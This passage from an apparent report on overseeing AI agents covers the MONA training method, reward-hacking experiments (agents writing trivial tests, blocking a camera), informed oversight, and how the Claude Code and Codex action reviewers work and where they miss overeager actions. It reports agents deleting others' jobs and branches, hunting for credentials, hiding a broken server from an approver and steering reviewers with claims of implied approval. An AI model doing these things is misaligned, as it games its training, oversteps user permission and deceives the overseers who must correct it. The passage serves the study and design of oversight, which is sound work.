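| | Score counts only the immediate effect | Score includes the approver's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own score reinforces a step | The agent never deletes the folder | MONA: the agent deletes if the approver expects a rebuild |
| Later rewards reinforce it too | The agent deletes if this pays off, and can also learn multi-step hacks | The agent gets more guidance, but can still learn multi-step hacks |

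MONA also differs from potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the policy with the highest total reward is a hack, it remains optimal under shaping, whereas MONA is meant to steer the agent away from it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to arrange later states or rewards. In their diagram, arrows run from each event to the events it affects. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its choice, through that thing, to a score that counts in its training. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, they stop at the immediate result of the step, its reward and its approval. If an upgrade made a flight changeable, an airline agent trained this way would gain nothing from being able to change the flight later, unless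 the approver counted that in the upgrade's favour.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to make the current step look better to the approver than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent may have picked up unwanted aims elsewhere or may find a hack by accident.

MONA also provably finds a best policy if the approval equals the future value under the best possible policy. If the approval instead equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert. It may do better because it picks whichever step has the best prospects if the expert were to take over afterwards, whereas an agent that imitates the expert can only match them.

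### Writing tests that are too easy

In one experiment, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told the agent to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little.

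They trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also used the code's score to reinforce the writing of the tests. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score, so the totals, ignoring the penalty for length, would be as follows.

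| | Test score, weighted | Code score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours trivial tests. MONA compares 0.09 with 0.08 and favours thorough ones.

The results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often writing the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that asked for code to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more of the reward it was trained on, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

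In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of the method's designers, Filan questioned how much of this was due to MONA. If the rater scored trivial and thorough tests equally, nothing in the training would discourage the trivial ones. Lindner agreed, but he thought the rater had slightly favoured thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a fair model of a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore needs an approver that at least slightly prefers the better step, but the approver doesn't have to recognise the hack.

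MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. An agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner says this sometimes happened and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it.

In a separate experiment on loan applications, the agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. Its decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training but not after MONA training.

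### Blocking the camera

To study longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box in the hole earned a reward of 1, and each move reduced the reward by 0.01. An agent could earn almost twice the intended reward by blocking the camera with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole.

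The experiment based approval on the future value of each state under a policy that pushes in only one box. It then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards count towards the agent's choice. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent behaved as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval. With large errors and a short horizon, the agent often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this by letting the agent learn more from the rewards themselves, and there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task without blocking the camera. Lindner put this range at roughly 5 to 15 steps in the interview. It narrowed as the approval got worse. In a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were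 safe because the hack took more steps to produce extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody will know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes.

A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and earns 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, chooses the second path and loses 91. If it looks three steps ahead, it chooses the first path again.

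Filan raised a more serious doubt about the noise, which is that people's errors are seldom random. Someone who misjudges a kind of step will probably misjudge it every time. Lindner agreed that random noise is fairly harmless and that systematic bias could cause more trouble. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an approver who consistently underestimates how often rebuilds fail.

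*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the near-perfect approval with approval learned from examples. Two simple models estimated how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

| | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
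| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The third comes from Heath's own training run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. In that run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it also rarely completed the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result can't show whether learned approval is safe.

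### When the forecast lets the reward back in

As the previous section described, some step graders score a step by having a model finish the task from there. Approval could be produced the same way, replacing a guess about the continuation with an actual one. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent took its first step, a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, took the second, and the frozen model's reward became the approval for the first step. The agent soon learned first steps that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

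The agent still learned from only one step at a time, but the approval for that step now included a reward earned later, so the agent had a reason to influence the later step's outcome. It didn't have to coordinate with its own future behaviour, because the frozen model responded predictably. The same shortcut in the test-writing task would probably reward trivial tests, since a frozen programmer model could pass them more easily.

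Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise basing approval on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. This excludes completion sampling as used in Math-Shepherd. They describe several ways to produce approval, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
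| The overseer predicts how useful the step is, given that the agent will continue | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the forecasting | It may foresee a high reward without mentioning that the method is unwanted |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
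| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect that judging a step by how useful the overseer predicts it will be is the right choice in many cases. This allows more plans than asking how the overseer would finish the task, because people can often evaluate a plan that they could not have devised or carried out.

A trustworthy simulation of the agent's next steps would help an approver decide whether to allow a single deletion. But if the simulation also supplies the agent's training signal, the agent can learn to do whatever the simulation mistakenly rewards. A company that trains the agent on its approvers' decisions would have to consider both effects.

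An approver who forecasts entirely in their head can still let a hack through. Filan, drawing on Ngo's argument about the novel, described a dangerous middle level of foresight, where the approver foresees the high reward but not the bad way of getting it, and so approves the step that prepares the hack. An approver who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to favour that step, and one who foresees both will refuse it. For example, an agent might set up a company or another program that is certain to meet its target, and the approver might not see that it will do so by improper means. In the airline case, a clerk would make this mistake by correctly predicting a satisfied passenger but overlooking the downgrade that follows. Lindner considered such cases possible but thought they would be less common than the other two, and had no general method for avoiding them.

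### Good plans that nobody can foresee

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its approver can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could discover the move because it learned from winning and losing, which Go defines exactly. The move would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a program trained on human approval of each move to learn.

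Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that this was the best example. When Lee returned to the board, he thought about the move for a long time and did not treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp some of its purpose. Filan thought a strong professional might have approved it, though a good amateur probably wouldn't have. He thought some openings that Go programs discovered later were more convincing examples, because people could see why they worked only after about ten more moves.

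How much approving one action at a time limits an agent depends on what the approver can recognise as good when shown it, which is usually more than they could have thought of themselves. Lindner said he often reads research proposals that he knows are good but would not have come up with. Filan suggested measuring this gap by training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement of each position and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and said the team had also hoped for more realistic demonstrations than it managed to produce.

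### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first and correct it when they found it. Agents have become much more capable since then, so this advice needs checking against each new system.

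They do see a case for using MONA earlier when a developer cares strongly about some safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, and doesn't trust the available monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Developers also have to decide how much an agent may do in one step. Since MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a step, Farquhar and colleagues want steps kept well below the size at which they could do unacceptable harm. Lindner would make them as large as possible within that limit, because a longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies. For a research task, he suggested letting the agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of waiting a day for the final result.

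All of this applies to training. Requiring approval for each step of an agent's work once it is deployed doesn't make the agent myopic. If ordinary training has taught it a multi-step hack, it can still submit the hack for approval one step at a time.

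## What does the approver need to be told about the next steps?

Most of what the approver needs to know follows from the rule derived earlier, which allows a step when the completion probability p is greater than L/(G + L). The approver needs to know what the agent intends to do next, since p is the probability that the agent completes that plan. The approver also needs p, the gain G if the plan succeeds, and the loss L if it stops partway.

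The rule compares a step only with doing nothing, but agents usually have several ways to do a job. With p = 0.9 and no backup, deleting the build folder is worth 5, so the rule allows it. Copying the folder first raises the value to 8.8, minus any downside of copying. An approver who doesn't know that a copy is possible will approve the deletion without one, even though copying first is the better option.

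The rule does not account for permission. If the folder belongs to a colleague who is still using it, the agent may have no right to delete it, even if the numbers favor deleting it.

| What the approver needs | For the build folder | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The intended continuation | A rebuild from the current source code | The agent's declared plan, or the user's request |
| The completion probability | 0.9 | The record of past rebuilds, the state of the build system |
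| The worth of the result against the alternatives | A gain of 10, against 0 for leaving the folder alone and 8.8 for copying it first | The user, and a list of other ways to do the job |
| The state left if the agent stops | No working copy, a loss of 40 | An inspection of the files and backups |
| Whether the user authorised this step | Did the user ask for a clean build of this project? | The user's messages and standing rules |

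### Why a good reason is not permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives several examples adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete it. Another user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project). It started deleting branches from the shared copy of the project, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In a third case, the agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

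Each action served the user's goal, but the job might have belonged to someone else, and the credentials might have been issued for a different task. The program that reviews actions in auto mode therefore has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether it relates to what the user wants. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

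Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* currently sets quite exact rules for what counts as approval. To allow a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, the user has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, but a restriction such as "wait until I review before deploying" holds until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that the review has happened.

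Permission for a goal covers only some of the steps towards it. A user who asks for a clean build has asked the agent to delete the old one, because that is part of making a clean build. But a request to repair a login page doesn't include permission to delete build files, even if stale ones are causing the fault and deleting them is the best repair. The approver may then agree with the agent's entire plan and still have to ask the user.

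Delegation makes it harder to tell what the user authorised. When a Claude Code agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewing program check the task at the handover, while it is still clear that the first agent, not the user, chose it.

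### Knowing what the agent knows

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, suggested that to judge an action well enough to guide the agent, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, and nothing more. He gives the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least the agent's evidence and thinking for at least as long.

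Meeting this standard is called *informed oversight*, and it is difficult even for a clever overseer. Suppose the approver expects nine rebuilds in ten to succeed and values the deletion at 5. But the agent has seen an error message showing that a server supplying one of the program's libraries is down, so only one rebuild in five will succeed and the deletion is worth −30. The approver reasoned soundly but had not seen the message.

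*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. An overseer B wants an agent A to serve B's goals, represented by a utility function U, as well as it can. A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y). This works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict which way B's estimate is wrong. In the example, A can predict that B will overvalue the deletion. The entry calls this problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even when B is smarter than A.

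One attempted solution, described in *informed oversight* on the forum LessWrong, lets the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. The overseer must then understand something about how the agent thinks, which ties the method to a particular kind of agent.

Another idea is to reward explanations. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to produce an action together with an explanation, and scoring it on the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a full explanation earns a bonus of 3:

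| What the agent does | Rating | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder and doesn't mention the server | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deletes the folder and mentions the server | −30 | 3 | −27 |
| Leaves the folder alone and explains why | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent does best by deleting the folder and keeping quiet. A bonus above 5 would fix this case, but a designer who doesn't know what the agent might hide can't tell how large the bonus has to be.

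This incentive affects agents trained on their overseer's ratings. An agent trained another way may have no reason to hide the broken server, but it could still leave the server out of a short progress message, and the approver would make the same mistake.

### The smallest useful explanation

Telling the approver everything the agent knows is rarely practical, because a long task can produce thousands of lines of output. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, have studied how little an observer needs to be told. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a plan puzzles people when it is best in the planner's model of the task but not in their own. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and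 costs.

*Model reconciliation* means correcting the observer's model until the plan makes sense. An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which must agree with the planner's own model. The explanation is complete if no other plan is better than the planner's in the corrected model. The planner looks for the smallest complete explanation.

In one example, a warehouse-style robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know the robot thinks tucking the arm is a wasted step. But the robot may topple over if it drives with its arm out, and a single correction, that it must tuck its arm before it can move, is enough to justify the step.

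The same could work for a build folder. An approver who believes the build tool replaces every outdated file will see no point in deleting the folder before rebuilding. If the agent explains that the tool leaves behind files whose source code no longer exists, the approver can understand the deletion without reading the rest of the build settings.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the observer learns something else. The robot must also lower its body before it moves, and tucking the arm does this automatically. If the observer later learns that the body must be lowered, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation that includes both facts remains valid after any later correction.

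Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method by randomly removing facts from the observer's model in three standard planning problems. In two of them, the observer's model differed from the agent's in ten places, and the smallest complete explanation needed one to three corrections. In the third, which concerned deliveries, it needed four or five out of five. Finding the explanation also took longer when the models differed more. For one problem with stacked blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

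The method assumes that the planner knows the observer's model and that the observer plans as well as the planner does. Neither assumption is safe when the observer is a busy user. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, adds that several explanations can tie for smallest, and that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

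The larger limitation for an approver is that these explanations only answer the question that *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) phrases as "Why plan π?", where π is the plan. From a good answer, the approver learns what the agent intends and why that plan beats the alternatives, but not how likely the agent is to finish or whether the user agreed to the deletion. If the agent's own model is wrong, even a perfect explanation will contain the same error.

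### How long a goal can stay hidden

Sometimes nobody can ask the agent for an explanation, and the approver has to infer its goal from what it does. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure how long that can take using *worst case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take while still following a best route to at least two different goals.

They use the example of an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. Passengers walk straight ahead and eventually turn left or right. In the worst case, a passenger takes four steps before an observer can tell which gate they are heading for. One well-placed barrier makes passengers choose a side at the start, which cuts this to zero without making anyone's shortest route longer.

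An agent that wants a clean build and one that only wants to free disk space may both start by deleting the build folder. The number of steps taken before the goal is clear is then 1, and the folder is gone by the time the second step shows the difference. If the developer adds a single command that deletes and rebuilds, an agent that wants a clean build and takes the shortest route will use it. A request for deletion alone then indicates some other goal, and the number falls to 0. Where the number can't be lowered, the approver at least knows how many of the first steps must be easy to undo.

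These results depend on agents taking the shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) recalculated the airport example for passengers who may walk up to two extra steps. Their goal can stay hidden for six steps, the single barrier no longer helps, and it takes three barriers to bring the number of hidden steps back to zero. An AI agent might well use two commands to delete and rebuild the folder when one would do, so an approver can't treat the deletion alone as proof of a different goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to agents that don't behave optimally, including ones whose behaviour a neural network has learned from human data.

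The measure also assumes that the observer sees everything. Keren et al. (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, dropped that assumption and counted the steps until the visible part of the agent's behaviour reveals its goal. They found that adding sensors in the right places reduces the number of steps. Designers of automated approvers make the same choice when they decide which parts of an agent's work the approver can see.

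### What two deployed reviewers see

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both let a second model approve actions in the user's place, but their designers chose to show the approving model different information.

The Claude Code reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions it submits. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes in prose, including descriptions of its commands, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, mainly because they can contain hostile instructions. Anthropic has since stopped showing the reviewer read-only lookups and started showing it CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project.

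The review has a quick first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
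| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

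Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. Its reviewer, Auto-review, considers only requests to go beyond those limits. Codex would usually delete a project's build folder without review, because the folder is inside the area it may change. In Claude Code, a shell command to delete the same folder would normally go to the reviewer.

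According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the progress updates the agent showed the user, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself without changing anything, though it rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separated the reviewer from the main agent. Training pushes the main agent to complete its task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, given the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After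 four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
| Agent's prose | Removed | Progress updates shown, hidden reasoning removed |
| Tool outputs | Removed | Shown |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
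| Blocks in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of reviewed actions, harmless or not |

The table doesn't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic collected real cases while OpenAI generated its own. The last row also mixes two measures. OpenAI reported that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it reviewed, but didn't say how many of the approvals or denials were mistakes.

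Claude Code and Codex both send the reason for a refusal back to the agent and tell it to find a safer method instead of trying to get around the decision. In most Claude Code sessions, the reason is only the name of the rule the action broke, which gives the agent little help in correcting its plan. Codex returns a written rationale. Repeated refusals eventually stop the agent or bring in the user.

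### What changes when users state the limits

In an outside study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both reviewers and the one in a third agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 tasks. The tasks require an agent to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files and branches. Many of the requests are deliberately vague. In one, the user asks the agent to delete outdated experiment files within a certain range but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

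The agents proposed 143 actions that the answer key ruled out. For 132 of these, neither the request nor any tool output stated the rule that the action broke, so a reviewer could only have guessed it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
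|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which seldom happens when a designer just makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient. The high rates in the first column come from deliberately ambiguous tasks, so they can't be compared with the developers' own figures. The added sentences were better than most users would write, because the researchers took them from the answer key.

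Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. When Yang and colleagues gave the Codex reviewer a stronger model and the original vague requests, it approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the standard model. Trębacz and colleagues, however, reported that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and understanding what the user wants.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed a forbidden action. Codex reached the correct final result in 99% of tasks, up from 34%.

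Some errors remained because a reviewer can recognise that permission is missing and still approve the action. OpenAI (2026) describes a reviewer that can allow low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them sufficiently. In one of the tests with stated limits, the Codex reviewer rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. It blocked all 46 that it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, it mentioned in its rationale that the action was reversible or limited in scope. It let a small possible loss make up for missing permission. That may be acceptable for a temporary file on the user's own machine, but a colleague could reasonably object to an agent deleting even a small amount of their work without permission.

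### Explanations that also persuade

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a login page. The agent finds in a test log that stale build files are causing the fault, writes "I'll clear the build folder and rebuild it", and submits the deletion for review. A reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the command can't tell why the agent wants to delete the folder. It could tell if it also saw the log and the agent's message. But the agent could also use its message to claim that "the user implicitly approved it earlier", one of the rationalisations Anthropic wants to keep from its reviewer.

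In Anthropic's tests, restoring the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Because it restored both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from the agent's messages. When the user's messages were also removed and the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

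These tests used actions that ought to be blocked, so they measured how often an explanation misleads the reviewer, but not how often the reviewer refuses a good plan because the explanation is missing. The wrongful-block rate of 0.4% suggests that such refusals are rare in ordinary work. But most ordinary actions need no explanation, so the rate could be much higher for steps that make sense only as part of a longer plan.

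A designer could let the reviewer use the agent's declared plan to forecast what comes next, but take permission only from the user's own words. The plan often appears only in the agent's own statements, so the reviewer may have no other source for it. The reviewer can read the user's messages for itself, so the agent's account of what the user agreed to adds little and could mislead. It is uncertain whether a language model can use the plan without letting it affect its judgment of permission, since Anthropic's reviewer misjudged consent even without reading the agent's prose.

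The agent can also put its plan into the command by joining the deletion and the rebuild with `&&`. Anthropic's reviewer treats the chain as one action, so the rebuild stays in the reviewer's input even when all the prose is removed. A message promising a rebuild doesn't commit the agent to doing it, though how often agents keep such promises is a separate question.

### Facts that a program can check

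Some of what the approver needs to know doesn't have to come from the agent. For the uncommitted work check mentioned earlier, Claude Code runs `git status` itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar check on where the agent is about to send code. The command alone may not show whether the code is going to the team's private repository, which may be routine, or to a public one, which may be a leak.

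The agent can't slant such a fact in favor of its plan, because the agent doesn't write it. But each check covers only what its designers thought of. Developers usually tell `git` to ignore build folders, and `git status` leaves out ignored files by default. So if the agent is about to delete a build folder, the check would show whether the source code has unsaved changes, but not that the folder contains the team's only working copy of the program.

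Facts also need a rule to be compared with. Yang and colleagues ran a common review procedure with nine models and gradually gave them more information:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Current owner, status and similar details as well | 59% | 1% |

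Knowing that a file belongs to Alex gives the reviewer no reason to protect it unless the reviewer also knows that Alex's files are off limits. For the vague requests, the extra information did reduce the share of permitted actions that the reviewers wrongly blocked, from 25% to 16%.

Cancelling a job shows why reviewers need both the limits and the tool outputs. The command contains only an identification number, and the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Reviewers given the limits but no tool outputs approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the outputs. Anthropic had accepted this weakness to keep hostile text away from its reviewer, which can't check whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

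A program could look up the job's owner and pass on only the name, so the reviewer gets the fact it needs without the rest of the output. Claude Code now has a setting that allows something close to this. A company can write a small program that runs after a tool call and attaches a note, which the reviewer reads as coming from the application. Claude Code also makes agents supply some facts in a form the reviewer can verify. If a deletion command refers to a folder through a variable whose value the reviewer can't see, the reviewer blocks it, and the agent can try again with the full path written out.

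For the build folder, a program could confirm that the source code is safe, that the library server is responding and that the last build succeeded. These checks would catch the broken server that the agent failed to mention, but the approver would still rely on the agent to run the rebuild.

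## How far can an agent's stated plan be trusted?

An agent that promises a rebuild may leave the build folder empty for different reasons. The build tool may have crashed when the agent tried to run it. The agent may have found that the project now uses another build system and sensibly dropped the old plan. Or the promise may have had little influence on the agent's actions, since a language model can write a plausible plan and then choose each action on other grounds.

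The approver sees the same empty folder each time, but the remedies differ. A record of past rebuilds helps to predict crashes, and an agent with a good reason to change course needs a way to get the new plan approved. If the promise was empty, the approver needs evidence other than the agent's words, or software that runs the rebuild regardless. (Securitists draw a related line between failures that a present decision could prevent and those it could not.)

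### Plans that agents write for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The tasks were 134 household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web and 204 from WebArena. The agent wrote a plan and then worked one step at a time with the plan in view, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

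A program counted a plan as kept if the agent's actions matched every checkable step in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. For example, an agent that planned to fetch a mug from the countertop could look on two countertops and still keep its plan. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans kept | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
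| Household chores | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Software repairs | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repairs.

An approver should not use these percentages as completion probabilities. A plan passes the test only if the agent keeps every step, so long plans fail easily. An agent that keeps each step 85% of the time, independently of the others, will keep a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. But someone approving a deletion mainly needs one later step, the rebuild. If the agent rebuilds the program but skips a promised check of the settings, it fails the test without doing any harm. The percentages can also be too high, because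 the test checks whether the agent took an action, not whether the action worked, so a rebuild that crashed could still count.

Many departures from the plan did no damage. Qwen kept to 24% of its household plans but completed 54% of the chores. People also found it hard to say what counts as a departure. Two people who independently judged 100 household runs agreed on 71, only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

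The most useful finding for an approver may be that a well-written plan was very weak evidence that the work would succeed. Oota and colleagues had another model score each household plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84, yet it completed only 48% of the chores. The correlation between a plan's score and success did not exceed 0.18 in any of the agent setups they compared.

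### Plans that someone else writes

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that agents received as instructions. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small as the model. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the repair. In each of the other seven settings, they either removed the plan, dropped one of two phases, added one of two others, moved the reproduction phase after the repair, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

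The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that first occur in the right order, and a figure that drops below 1 if the agent adds phases that weren't in the plan. An agent that completes only half the planned phases, finding the code and changing it but submitting the result untested, gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.63. An agent can therefore get a middling score even if it skips every safeguard in the plan.

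The models followed the plan to very different degrees. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems but kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Devstral-small went through all four phases in order, and it often reproduced the bug first even when the instructions put that step after the repair. Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the standard phases, whereas the DeepSeek models tended to find the code, change it and stop.

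All four models solved fewer problems without the standard plan and more when they received reminders. But Liu and colleagues do not recommend aiming for strict compliance. Some repairs succeeded only when the agent had no plan, because under the standard plan it wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average, though this comparison covers only 31 problems.

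The study by Oota and colleagues is more relevant to approval, because an approver normally reads a plan the agent wrote. The work on instructed plans matters when the approver writes the plan. Someone who tells an agent to copy a folder before deleting it can't assume the agent will follow that order. Devstral-small's habits also suggest that an agent's record on similar tasks can be a better guide to its next steps than the instructions it was given.

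### Does written reasoning show what comes next?

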